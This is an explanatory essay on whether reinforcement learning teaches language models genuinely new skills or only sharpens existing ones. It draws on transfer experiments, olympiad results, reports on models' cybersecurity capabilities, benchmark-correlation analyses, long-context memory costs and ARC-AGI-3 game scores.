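RL might teach a model new skills, or it might only make the model use its existing skills more reliably. In April 2025, Yue and colleagues argued for the second possibility in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* Their argument uses pass@1, the chance that a single attempt at a problem is correct, and pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct.

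Suppose that before RL a model solves each of ten problems in 10% of its attempts. Its pass@1 is 10%, but its pass@64 is 1 − 0.9⁶⁴, or about 99.9%. Suppose that after RL it always solves six of the problems and never solves the other four. Its pass@1 and pass@64 are then both 60%. The trained model is better for someone who wants a single answer, but the untrained one is slightly better for someone who can check nine attempts at each problem, because 1 − 0.9⁹ is about 61%.

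Cheng and colleagues report that Yue's group found RL did not improve pass@k when k was large, and concluded that RL wasn't giving models fundamentally new abilities. Other researchers had improved models' reasoning with random or incorrect rewards, or by training on a single example. Such training can hardly teach a new skill, so it must have brought out abilities the models already had. These effects were strong in Qwen models and much weaker in other families.

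One reply is that RL has to run for longer, as Mingjie Liu, Shizhe Diao and colleagues argued in *ProRL* (2025). They reported that prolonged training led a model to solutions the original version couldn't find even in a very large number of attempts, particularly on tasks it had been bad at.

Cheng and colleagues found that the answer depended on the task and the model. On the AIME, their untrained 7-billion-parameter model caught up with the trained one at 64 attempts, as Yue's group would expect, but the untrained 32-billion-parameter model never did. On Zebra Puzzles, RL extended what models of both sizes could solve. Making the trained models choose their words more randomly improved pass@k at large k. So a low pass@k can mean that a model keeps giving similar answers even though it is still able to find others.

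The line between improving an old skill and teaching a new one is even harder to draw when a task combines several old skills. Suppose a task has ten steps, and a model gets each step right 30% of the time. It would complete the whole task about once in 170,000 attempts, so RL would almost never have a success to reward. But the model would complete a two-step version 9% of the time. A developer could start with that version and lengthen the task as the model improved. If practice eventually made each step 95% reliable, the model would complete all ten steps about 60% of the time. The model could already do the task on very rare occasions before this training, but a user would reasonably call the result a new skill.

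RL can therefore produce skills that are new for practical purposes. But Cheng and colleagues' models got better at Zebra Puzzles after practising Zebra Puzzles, so the result doesn't settle whether each skill needs its own training loop.

### Agents in unfamiliar environments

Office work usually takes a series of actions, not a single answer. For the Meta study *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in four simple text-based environments. WebShop is an online shop, ALFWorld is a house with chores, SciWorld is a laboratory, and Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player has to push a box to a target without getting it stuck.

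The researchers trained the model in one environment at a time and tested it in all four. Before RL, the model in this table had learned to imitate examples from every environment except Sokoban. The figures are percentages of tasks completed.

| RL training | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| ALFWorld | 82.5 | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
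| WebShop | 17.0 | 67.0 | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | 49.8 | 13.0 |
| SciWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | 38.2 |

The model improved greatly in the environments it trained in but got worse in all the others. So when Liu and colleagues call an environment good for generalisation, they mostly mean that training in it harms performance elsewhere less. By that standard, SciWorld and Sokoban were the best and ALFWorld was the worst. ALFWorld's realism evidently didn't help, since Sokoban is an abstract box-pushing game.

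Liu and colleagues point to two other properties. One is how much information the model has to read at each step, which averaged 1,572 characters in ALFWorld and 3,114 in Sokoban. The other is how much planning a task takes, which they estimated from the average number of actions per attempt, ranging from 33.9 in WebShop to 44.0 in Sokoban. With only four environments, these properties could match the ranking by chance, and the researchers call the evidence indicative rather than conclusive.

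One experiment tested whether the amount of information a model reads during training affects how well it does in unfamiliar environments. In half of the training attempts, researchers added irrelevant details to the text, such as a monitor in the house displaying a random shopping page, but kept the goal and the correct actions the same. Across 15 comparisons in unfamiliar environments, the added details improved results in 11, worsened them in three and made no difference in one. For example, after training on WebShop, the model's success rate in ALFWorld was 25.8% with the extra details and 17.0% without them. The rate before reinforcement learning was 21.9%, so WebShop training improved performance in ALFWorld only with the extra details. The details probably helped because the model had to find the relevant information instead of memorising how scenes are usually described.

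Written reasoning also seems to help. When the model trained in ALFWorld without writing out its reasoning before each action, its success rate in WebShop was 1.0%, compared with 30.5% when it did reason. The difference was much smaller in ALFWorld, and in another pair of runs the model did slightly better without reasoning (77.0% against 73.0%). A developer who tested only in the training environment might therefore conclude that reasoning wasted tokens. Reasoning didn't help in every case, though, as the model did better at Sokoban without it after WebShop training.

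Imitating examples before RL, which Liu and colleagues treat as a form of mid-training, helped preserve some skills during RL but left others more likely to decline. They compared the model in the table with one that hadn't imitated the examples. After RL in ALFWorld, WebShop success fell less in the model that had seen the examples (from 38.3% to 30.5%) than in the one that hadn't (from 34.4% to 15.2%). But in Sokoban, which the examples left out, success fell from 14.1% to 9.8% in the model that had seen the examples and rose from 12.5% to 14.0% in the other.

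This is weak evidence, because Sokoban was the only environment left out. Still, it suggests that preparing models for selected skills may make other skills easier to lose, and a company that tests only the selected skills wouldn't notice.

### Practice in one simulated company

*EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) reports a better result with a much larger model, the 357-billion-parameter GLM 4.6. The environment simulates the customer-support department of a fictional computer-parts shop, with 23 software tools and more than 2,500 records of customers, orders, products and policies. A task might be to decide whether a customer qualifies for a refund. Specialists wrote the tasks and marking schemes, and another language model did the marking. In training, GLM 4.6 earned partial credit for each requirement it met, but in the test it had to meet all of them.

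After one pass of training on 1,000 tasks, GLM 4.6's success rate on 150 tasks it hadn't seen rose from 25.37% to 36.76%, equivalent to about 17 more tasks. This put it ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 (33.49%) and almost level with GPT-5.1 (36.86%), according to Mehta (2026), a shorter workshop version of *Corecraft*.

All 150 tasks came from the same invented shop, with the same tools and policies, so this improvement is mostly evidence for the value of dedicated training. The evidence for transfer comes from three outside tests, where Mehta and colleagues report gains of 4.5% on calling software functions, 7.4% on retail customer service, and 6.8% on Tool Decathlon, which consists of long tasks across 32 applications. The retail test closely resembles the training tasks, but Tool Decathlon is much less similar.

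The researchers describe a mistake that suggests how such transfer could happen. When asked for all of a product's orders in November, GPT-5.2 ran a search that could return at most ten results, got exactly ten, and didn't look for more. A model that learned to suspect that exactly ten results might be incomplete could use that habit with other search tools. But all three outside tests involve using tools, so they wouldn't show whether the training had damaged other abilities.

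All six researchers work at Surge AI, which built the environment and is one of the data suppliers now in this market. They suggest that the transfer came from realistic workflows, varied tasks and marking schemes written by experts, the features that make environments expensive. They report no comparison with a cheaper or less realistic environment, so any practice with tools might have produced the same gains. Liu and colleagues' Sokoban result is a reason to doubt that realism was essential.

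### More environments

None of these studies tests what supporters of breadth mean by it, which is training across many environments with different rules. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026), a position paper, distinguishes this from adding more attempts or more tasks. For example, another thousand customer-support tasks set in the same shop would add practice but no new environments.

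Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *RLVE*. They built 400 small environments, each a program that generates one type of problem and checks the answers. The problems include sorting numbers, solving Sudoku puzzles, and finding a route that visits every point in a network exactly once. When a model gets at least 90% of the hardest current problems right, the program starts generating harder ones.

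Zeng and colleagues set aside 50 environments for testing and trained models on up to 256 of the others. Models trained on more environments did better in the ones they hadn't seen. In another experiment, the researchers trained on all 400 environments, starting from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already received more than 20,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning. Its average score across six outside tests of mathematics, programming and logic rose by 3.37 percentage points. Continuing the model's original training raised the average by 0.49 points, even with more than three times as much computing power.

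This is good experimental support for Amodei's expectation about breadth. But all 400 environments contain self-contained problems with checkable answers, and other studies found transfer easiest between tasks that need similar reasoning. The new environments were also more varied than the original training and adjusted their difficulty, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of variety.

*EnvFactory* (2026) describes training three small Qwen3 models on 50, 75 and 85 sets of simulated software tools. Their scores on an outside tool-use test rose as the number of sets increased. The paper reports diminishing returns because scores rose more between 50 and 75 sets than between 75 and 85. But the first step added 25 sets and the second added only ten, so the comparison doesn't show that each new set helped less.

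*A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) compared training on 25,000 real programming-contest problems with training on 20,000 artificial ones from four environments. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model did better on mathematics tests after training on the artificial problems. It also solved more programming problems at least once in ten attempts (pass@10). The variety of the artificial problems may be the reason, but they can differ from real ones in other ways.

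To isolate the effect of breadth, researchers would have to spread the same number of tasks over more environments while keeping computing power fixed. They would also have to test the models on work that looks nothing like the training tasks.

### What small models can show

Most of these models have no more than 8 billion parameters, and it isn't clear how size affects transfer. Hu and colleagues found that larger models gained more in the subjects they trained on than in others, and Tan and colleagues saw some of their larger models get worse at logic. But Cheng and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter model could solve more with repeated attempts than their smaller one. *EnvScaler* (2026), a study of artificial tool-use environments, offers a reason larger models might do better. Small models explore poorly and learn from misleading rewards, so they pick up strategies that don't work in new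 environments.

Many of the experiments also used Qwen models, which have improved even when trained with random rewards. Some of the gains on subjects the models weren't trained on may therefore be due to a peculiarity of Qwen.

Results from the small models show that RL on difficult reasoning problems does not automatically make a model better at everything, and that narrow training can damage other skills. Cheng and colleagues' results with mixed training data suggest that developers can prevent much of this damage by training on several fields together.

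Supporters of broad training can accept all these findings, because they already expected training on a narrow range of tasks to improve little else. Experiments that train on one field, or even six, can't show what training on thousands of environments would do. RLVE gives some reason for optimism, but its few hundred puzzles are far less varied than office work.

If Cheng and colleagues are right about pre-training, the largest models may also transfer more skills because they were trained on more text. Accounting, for example, might improve with almost any reasoning practice, as mathematics does. Work on the biologist's slides probably wouldn't, because training text mostly leaves out a laboratory's methods and habits. Transfer would then be weakest for small, local tasks, where a dedicated training loop is also hardest to justify.

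## What the record of frontier models shows

AI companies rarely publish controlled transfer experiments on their largest models, but they do publish test scores. Over several years, these scores show general models taking over tasks that engineers had first built specialised systems to do. Each time, later developers can skip some of the dedicated work, though how much depends on what the general model was trained on.

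### Programming contests

In 2024, OpenAI entered o1-ioi in the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a prestigious programming contest. The system was a specialised version of o1, the company's first large reasoning model. According to OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), engineers gave o1 further RL on hard programming problems and designed a strategy specifically for the contest.

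The strategy took advantage of the contest rules, which let contestants submit up to 50 programs for each problem and gave marks for each subtask they solved. o1-ioi wrote 10,000 programs for every subtask, along with a set of test inputs. The engineers' software grouped together programs that gave the same outputs on those inputs, ranked the groups, and submitted the best program from the best group, starting with the hardest subtask. The engineers had tuned the ranking on problems from previous years.

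OpenAI later gave the same six problems to o3, a newer general model, without this strategy. For each problem, o3 wrote about 1,000 programs, and staff submitted the 50 that had taken the most computation to write. The contest was out of 600 points, and a gold medal required about 360.

| System | How OpenAI chose the programs | Submissions per problem | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi | At random | 50 | 156 |
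| o1-ioi | Hand-designed strategy | 50 | 213 |
| o1-ioi | No selection | 10,000 | 362 |
| o3 | Most computation used | 50 | 396 |

The hand-designed strategy added 57 points, but o1-ioi finished only in the middle of the field. It passed the gold-medal threshold when OpenAI allowed 10,000 submissions, so it could write good enough programs, but the software couldn't reliably pick them out. o3 did more of the checking itself. It often wrote a second program that was slow but simple, then compared its outputs with those of the fast one. This method emerged during RL without anyone designing it, and it replaced part of what the engineers had built by hand.

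On Codeforces, a website that hosts programming contests, o1 had a rating of 1673. Extra RL on programming raised it to 1807, rejecting programs that failed the sample tests raised it to 2092, and the full strategy raised it to 2214. An early version of o3 reached 2724, better than 99.8% of competitors. That was 1,051 points above o1, compared with the 541 points that all the dedicated work added.

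This is strong evidence that hand-designed contest strategies can become obsolete quickly, but much weaker evidence against dedicated practice. OpenAI trained o3 with far more computing power than o1 and didn't disclose how many contest problems o3 had practised on. Sutskever describes developers collecting every contest problem they can find, which would explain the result without any general skill. OpenAI also reported that o3 did 22.8% better than o1 at fixing bugs in real software, and took this as a sign that o3's reasoning extends beyond contests, but o3 may have practised fixing bugs too.

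Researchers still use hand-designed strategies. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) used one much like OpenAI's to get a gold-medal score on the 2025 IOI problems from gpt-oss-120b, a model anyone can download. By then, companies had claimed gold-medal scores for several of their own models, often without disclosing their methods, so outsiders can't tell whether those models still needed such a strategy.

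### The mathematics olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) sets school students six problems, each worth seven points, and asks for proofs. In 2024, two specialised systems from Google DeepMind, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together scored 28 out of 42 points, enough for a silver medal. According to *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025), those systems needed experts to translate the problems into formal languages such as Lean, in which a computer can check every step of a proof, and to translate the proofs back. The computation took two to three days.

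A year later, a version of DeepMind's general model Gemini scored 35 points, a gold-medal score. It read the official problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language, within the students' 4.5-hour time limit. OpenAI also reported a gold-medal score, but only Google had officially entered, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025).

Gemini was a more general system than AlphaProof, but DeepMind had still prepared it for the contest. Luong and Lockhart say it received extra RL using theorem-proving data, access to a selection of good solutions, and general tips on IMO problems in its instructions. OpenAI claimed that its model was not specific to the IMO and used only general-purpose techniques, according to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*. Even if that is true, a general-purpose model could have been trained on many olympiad problems.

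The preparation may have added less than it seemed to. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* notes that several models released before the 2025 contest did fairly well on its problems. The best of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, solved one of the harder problems when graders counted the best of four attempts. Epoch AI concluded that the gold-medal model had realised potential already visible in released models. If so, the special preparation was similar to the RL that makes a small model more likely to solve problems it can already sometimes solve.

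By July 2026, the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) could no longer separate the best models. Its organisers gave full marks to entries from two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu (RedNote). Only seven of the 666 human contestants matched them, according to The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026). The investor Deedy Das reported perfect scores for four more models, including one each from OpenAI and Anthropic, but Jurnalul's *Inteligența artificială a luat scor perfect la Olimpiada Internațională de Matematică* (2026) says AI agents graded those four without the organisers' involvement.

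Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that, in Anthropic's own test, the model wrote four proofs for each problem without tools or special software around it. Three AI models judged all 24 proofs correct. Two of the judges were other Claude models, which makes it more important that human experts also gave full marks to the six proofs they checked. Opus 5 scored 42 points, and the cut-off for a gold medal was 29.

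In two years, a general model surpassed the results that specialised systems had needed translators and days of computation to achieve. Developers no longer have to build a separate system for olympiad mathematics, but they may still have to supply a lot of practice in mathematics. Official certification doesn't help answer this question either, because the IMO's 2025 review covered only the proofs, not the model that produced them or its training.

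### Where Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability came from

In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected companies and software developers access to Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was very good at finding security flaws and writing working attacks that exploit them. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, "We did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities." They attributed the capabilities to general improvements in coding, reasoning and the ability to work independently.

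Anthropic's previous leading model, Opus 4.6, had found a set of flaws in the Firefox browser but turned them into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times. The UK government's AI Security Institute also called Mythos Preview a step up in a field that was already improving quickly, though its tests did not measure where the ability came from.

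A jump of this size can happen without a new skill. When a task takes many steps, gradual progress on each step can look like a sudden new ability to do the whole task.

The word "explicitly" doesn't rule out related training, however, and Carlini and colleagues don't say in this statement how much coding practice Mythos Preview had received, or what kind. AI companies train their models heavily on programming. A model that has practised repairing software has read a lot of unfamiliar code, run it, and worked out why it fails, much as someone does when looking for a security flaw. The researchers write that the improvements that help the model fix flaws also help it exploit them.

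The news article *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* later repeated the claim in a stronger form, reporting that Anthropic didn't train the model on security-related tasks. Anthropic's own statement allows for some such training, for example on writing secure code or repairing known flaws, as long as it wasn't meant to teach the model the attacks. Anthropic also has a reason to favor its explanation, since a company that had deliberately taught a model to break into computers would face harder questions.

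Anthropic was more definite about Opus 5, released in July 2026. In its system card, the company wrote that it did not deliberately train this model on cybersecurity tasks and that any skill it showed probably came from general improvement. The results make a useful comparison with Opus 4.8, the model it replaced, and with Mythos 5, a later version of the Mythos line:

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
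|---|---|---|---|
| Found at least some flaw in a piece of open-source software | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| Wrote a full working attack on Firefox | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
| Completed a simulated multi-stage operation | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

Opus 5 caught up with Mythos 5 at finding security flaws but remained well behind at exploiting them. In *Claude Opus 5*, the AI commentator Zvi says he thinks this is partly because Anthropic avoided the relevant training. If he is right, general training supplied nearly all of the skill of finding flaws but only part of the closely related skill of exploiting them. But Mythos 5 is also more powerful in some other respects, and neither Zvi nor Anthropic has shown that its advantage came from security training.

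Opus 5 is the best public example of a valuable skill, in this case security, improving without its own training project. The spreadsheet and legal skills that companies advertise could come from practice on exactly those skills, but the developer of Opus 5 says it avoided training the model on security. The example doesn't show that a skill can improve without practice on anything similar. In the experiments on small models, practice in mathematics sometimes helped with programming because both need the same kind of reasoning, and programming is closer to security than to mathematics. It would be more surprising if a model learned to recognise one laboratory's macrophages without special training.

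### Skills that lag behind

Models don't improve at all kinds of work at about the same time, as they might be expected to if general training supplied every skill. But progress on different kinds of work is difficult to compare, because a score of 90% on one test and 30% on another may mean only that the second test is harder. METR avoids this problem by measuring a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that the model completes half the time. A task's length is how long it takes a human professional.

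METR first measured horizons on software and research tasks, then extended the comparison to other kinds of work in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). In an early version of the analysis, the best models had horizons of about an hour and a half on software, and similar ones on science questions, mathematics contests and understanding video. Their horizon for operating a computer through its screen was about 100 times shorter, or around a minute. This lag may be due as much to tools and practice environments as to general ability.

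A hundredfold gap is 6.6 doublings. Software horizons were doubling every four to seven months, so if computer use improved at the same rate, it would reach the mid-2025 software level 27 to 46 months later. That is a long delay for a basic office skill. Developers have since made progress. On OSWorld 2.0, a newer test of computer use, Opus 5 scored 70.6%, compared with 55.7% for Opus 4.8.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page that tracks new results, reports similar exponential trends in different kinds of work, but at different absolute levels. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude, so a model that can do a day of programming might fail at work in another field that takes a person a few minutes. METR also warns that an eight-hour horizon refers to what a new employee or an outside contractor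 could do in eight hours. A longtime employee can do more in that time because she already knows the code and the people. Patel's argument about company-specific knowledge concerns this difference.

Robotics could provide a harder test. Text and code contain little information about how tightly to hold an egg, so a robot model can't get as much of its skill from pre-training as a programming model can. The key measure is how much new data the robot needs, which depends on what is new about the situation. Suppose a robot has practised clearing tables in 500 homes and then clears one in a home it has never seen. It has generalised to a new home, but because its developer prepared it for the task, this counts only as system-centric generalisation under Chollet's distinction.

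If a robot needed only ten demonstrations to learn to fold a pushchair that neither it nor its developer had dealt with before, a family could teach it. If it needed 10,000, the developer would have to run a training project, and would do so only if many families owned the same pushchair. Byrnes's standard is a person who becomes competent with an unfamiliar robot within hours. A video of a robot working in a new home is weak evidence that it meets that standard unless the developer also reports how long the robot practised the task elsewhere.

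### One general ability or many separate ones

Different skills may reach different levels and still depend on one underlying ability. Psychologists look for such an ability by checking whether people who do well on one test also do well on others. Krakauer (2026) points out in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that "general intelligence" in this tradition describes correlations between abilities, not simply how many abilities someone has. A model could have thousands of skills without having general intelligence in this sense.

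Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* compares how different tests rank the same models. A rank correlation of 1 means two tests put the models in the same order, and 0 means the orders are unrelated. The median correlation across pairs of tests is 0.73. It is 0.79 for pairs from the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. So a model's rank on a mathematics test predicts its rank on a programming test almost as well as it predicts its rank on another mathematics test.

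A second analysis, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, tries to explain the scores with as few factors as possible. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation between models, then the next such sum that is independent of the first, and so on. The first component captures about half of the variation. Every test shown has a positive weight in it, and the weights are fairly similar, so Epoch AI calls it general capability.

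The second component is much smaller, and barely larger than random data would produce. Models with a high value on it tend to score well on tasks where they take actions and poorly on vision and advanced mathematics. The five models with the highest values were all versions of Claude, so Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness".

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the large first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and developers have to work on each one, but every developer works on all of them because customers want models that can do many things. Test scores look roughly the same in both worlds.

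An extreme example shows why. Suppose a company has separate teams for law and programming, and neither team's work helps the other. Both teams make steady progress, so the company's 2022 model scores 20 on both subjects, its 2024 model 50 and its 2026 model 80. The law and programming scores are perfectly correlated, although no skill transfers between the subjects. They correlate because both rise with time, or with the total money the company has spent.

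Epoch AI gives a real example of the same problem. METR's results cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any test would put models that far apart in the same order. Tests could more easily rank models differently if the models were released within a few months of each other. Most models have scores on only some of the tests, so Epoch AI estimated each missing score from the five most similar cases, which probably also makes the results look more uniform than they are.

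Claudiness is interesting because it allows a comparison between models of about the same age from different companies, which avoids the problem of dates. Anthropic concentrated on programming and agents, and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI treats this as a bit of evidence for the contingent world. That weight is about right, because the component is barely distinguishable from noise and the Claude models in the top five date from 2024 and early 2025. Opus 5 has since got full marks on the IMO problems, which could mean that general ability caught up or that Anthropic did more work on mathematics.

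Other researchers disagree about the number of factors. *ADELE technical blog* describes two 2023 studies, one that found a single general factor and another that found three (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling). The results depend on which tests and models a study includes. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* extends Epoch AI's scale to four dimensions, partly because some tests are trivial for people but hard for models, so no single difficulty scale works for both.

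Epoch AI suggests a better test, which is to find a task unlike anything in the models' training and see whether scores on it still follow general capability. They should in a deep world but not in a contingent one. If Anthropic's account is right, hacking is close to such a task for Opus 5, and scores on it did rise with general ability. But as Epoch AI also points out, people outside the companies don't know what a model saw in training, so they can't say which tasks are unusual for it.

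### What "general" training contains

Public descriptions of how frontier models were trained are too vague to settle the question. Anthropic says it trained Opus 5 on a mixture of public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and data generated by other models, followed by "rigorous post-training and fine-tuning". That description would fit whether or not the model had practised in spreadsheet environments.

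Even companies sometimes get the details of their own training wrong. ARC-AGI-1, the first version of Chollet's puzzle collection, has a public training set, a public test set and a semi-private set for official scores. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 at first stated that the company had trained the model only on the public training set. Anthropic later corrected this, explaining that it had combined the two public sets and trained on a new selection from both. The correction did not affect the official score, which came from the semi-private set. But Opus 4.5 had already been trained on this type of puzzle, so its score partly measures the skill that Chollet wanted to distinguish from intelligence. This is known only because Anthropic disclosed it, and companies disclose nothing comparable for most of the skills they advertise.

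## Whether systems can learn a job while doing it

A model that learned quickly on the job could do work its developer had never prepared it for. It can keep what it learns in its input, in notes it writes for later sessions, or in its weights, if its developer uses the work to update them.

### What fits in the input

A model can take in only so much material at once, a limit called its context window. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* gives the example of Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose window of 1 million tokens would hold ten copies of the first Harry Potter book.

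As a model processes text, each of its layers computes two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value, and stores them in the KV cache. To generate the next token, the model uses the keys to find relevant earlier tokens and then draws on their values. A correction that a biologist typed an hour ago can change the model's answer because its keys and values are still in the cache.

This takes a lot of memory. Llama 3 70B, an openly available Meta model with 70 billion parameters, stores two lists of 1,024 numbers per token in each of its 80 layers, and each number takes two bytes. The total is 2 × 1,024 × 80 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, which matches the 320 KB per token that Patel gives in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. A million tokens need about 320 GB, more than twice the 140 GB needed for the model's weights. Users can share the weights, but each needs a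 separate cache.

The model's weights hold 1.12 × 10¹² bits (70 billion parameters × 16 bits), and Meta trained them on 15 trillion tokens, so training stores about 0.075 bits per token. The cache uses about 35 million times as much storage per token. Patel thinks this temporary store lets models learn so quickly from their input, but also makes the method hard to extend to months of work.

However, the ratio compares storage rather than learning. By Ord's estimate, picking out a token takes only about 16 bits, so most of the 2.6 million bits in the cache are results that the model could recalculate. The cache could therefore be compressed a lot, and newer designs take some advantage of this. Sparse attention saves computation by reading only part of the cache for each new token, while other methods save memory by replacing the stored entries with fewer ones.

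Patel has suggested that six months on a job might take 10 million or 100 million tokens. At Llama 3's rate of memory use per token, 100 million tokens would need 32,000 GB for a single user, or 3,200 GB if compression saved 90%. Epoch AI sees context windows of 10 billion tokens as a possible route to continual learning, and these would need 100 times as much memory.

Amodei told Patel that nothing prevents longer context windows and that the remaining problems are engineering. He said models often get worse as the input grows because they were trained on short inputs, which Patel took as a sign of weak transfer. If Amodei is right, some of the failures people see in long sessions come from a training choice rather than a limit of the method. Training on longer inputs would take more computation, however, and Patel pointed out that a developer could then make fewer attempts with the same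 computing power.

### Reading the code instead of working there for six months

Programming is Amodei's main example of how far this can go. A new employee might take six months to understand a company's code, whereas a model can take the code as input and start work. Amodei said that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, rarely complain that the model hasn't worked at their company for a year.

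Patel replied that programming has an unusual advantage, because the code serves as an external memory and few other jobs have anything like it. Amodei took this as support for his own point, arguing that if reading the code gives a model everything a person would have learned in six months, then reading can replace learning on the job wherever the information is available. They hardly disagree about this, and the remaining dispute is over how much of other jobs anyone has written down.

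Patel gives the example of his video editors, who learn over many months what he and his audience like. He rates models at about seven out of ten for picking good clips from a transcript, but he has no way to help them improve as he would an employee. Amodei expects a future model to look through Patel's old interviews, the history of his edits and listeners' reactions online, and to ask the staff questions. He guesses that this is one to three years away and calls the guess roughly 50/50.

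An hour of video takes about a million tokens, according to Patel, so 100 hours of old interviews would fill 32,000 GB of cache at Llama 3's rate. The model could read transcripts instead, but they wouldn't show a guest scratching his head, which was Amodei's example of something an editor might cut.

### Notes for the next session

A model can also summarise what it has learned and save the summary in a file that later sessions load into their input. Programming tools use a similar method, called compaction, within a session. When the conversation gets too long, the model writes a summary and continues from that. A 5,000-token summary can replace a million-token session, and any number of copies of the model can read it, but anything the model left out is lost.

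*Prosaic Continual Learning*, a forum essay, argues that even without a breakthrough, long inputs and good memories can replace weight updates for most practical purposes. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, made a similar point in *What comes next with reinforcement learning*, a post in his newsletter Interconnects. For example, ChatGPT can refer to past conversations, including those where a user corrected it, and so avoid repeating a mistake even though its weights haven't changed.

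Patel doubts that notes can pass on a skill. He imagines a student who tries the saxophone for the first time, writes down what went wrong, and hands the notes to another beginner, who does the same. No set of notes would make the tenth student a saxophonist. The analogy works well for skills that people can't put into words, but many lessons from an office job are easy to write down, such as which manager wants the figures in thousands. Reading the biologist's slides falls in between. She could write down what distinguishes a macrophage from a lookalike and attach pictures, but a new colleague would probably still need practice.

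### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, the latest successor to Chollet's puzzles, is a set of games that tests more directly how well models learn from experience without changing their weights. Each game takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares. The player can press a few keys or click on a square, but gets no instructions and isn't told the goal. It has to work out what the actions do and what counts as winning, then win a series of harder levels that combine what it has learned.

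According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), humans can solve every game, because the foundation gave each game to ten members of the public and kept only the games that at least two of them completed. A typical attempt lasted 7.4 minutes.

The score depends on how much experience a player needs. Each level's score is (h/a)², up to a cap, where h is the number of actions a person needs to finish the level and a is the number the model needs. If a person takes 10 actions, a model that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. The games count equally, but later levels within a game count for more.

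When the foundation released the games in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes how two models released soon afterward failed in different ways. Opus 4.7 would settle on a wrong theory of a game and keep playing according to it. In one game, GPT-5.5 detected that objects were mirrored, but its reasoning kept returning to whether the game was Tetris, Frogger or Pong.

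The test software caused part of the trouble. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the software threw away a model's private reasoning after every action, leaving only its moves and brief notes. It also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. A single picture of the grid takes at least 4,096 characters, so the model could see no more than about 42 of them at a time. The missing reasoning may help explain why GPT-5.5 kept reopening questions it had already settled.

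OpenAI changed both settings for a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so that the model kept its reasoning and used compaction instead of deletion. Its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would score 48%.

In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a similar comparison for OpenAI's newest model on 55 games that ARC Prize keeps private. In the standard setup, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. In the other setup, OpenAI's software preserved Astra's reasoning and summarised long conversations.

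| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | OpenAI's context management |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol had used the standard setup. The fair comparison is between Sol's 7.8% and Astra's 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

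Astra kept unusually good notes, inventing a compact notation for the positions of objects, the rules it had found and the moves it planned. It reached 62.7% in the table with those notes alone, so a model can preserve much of what it has learned in writing. But Astra did much better when it could also keep its reasoning, even over games that take people only minutes. Information missing from the notes could matter more in a job that lasts months.

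Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels when run with OpenAI's context management and maximum effort. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead on this measure even after models began to finish the games. At least in this format, a current model can learn an unfamiliar task from less experience than most people need. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that models can only do what they have practised.

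### Could practice on similar games explain the rise?

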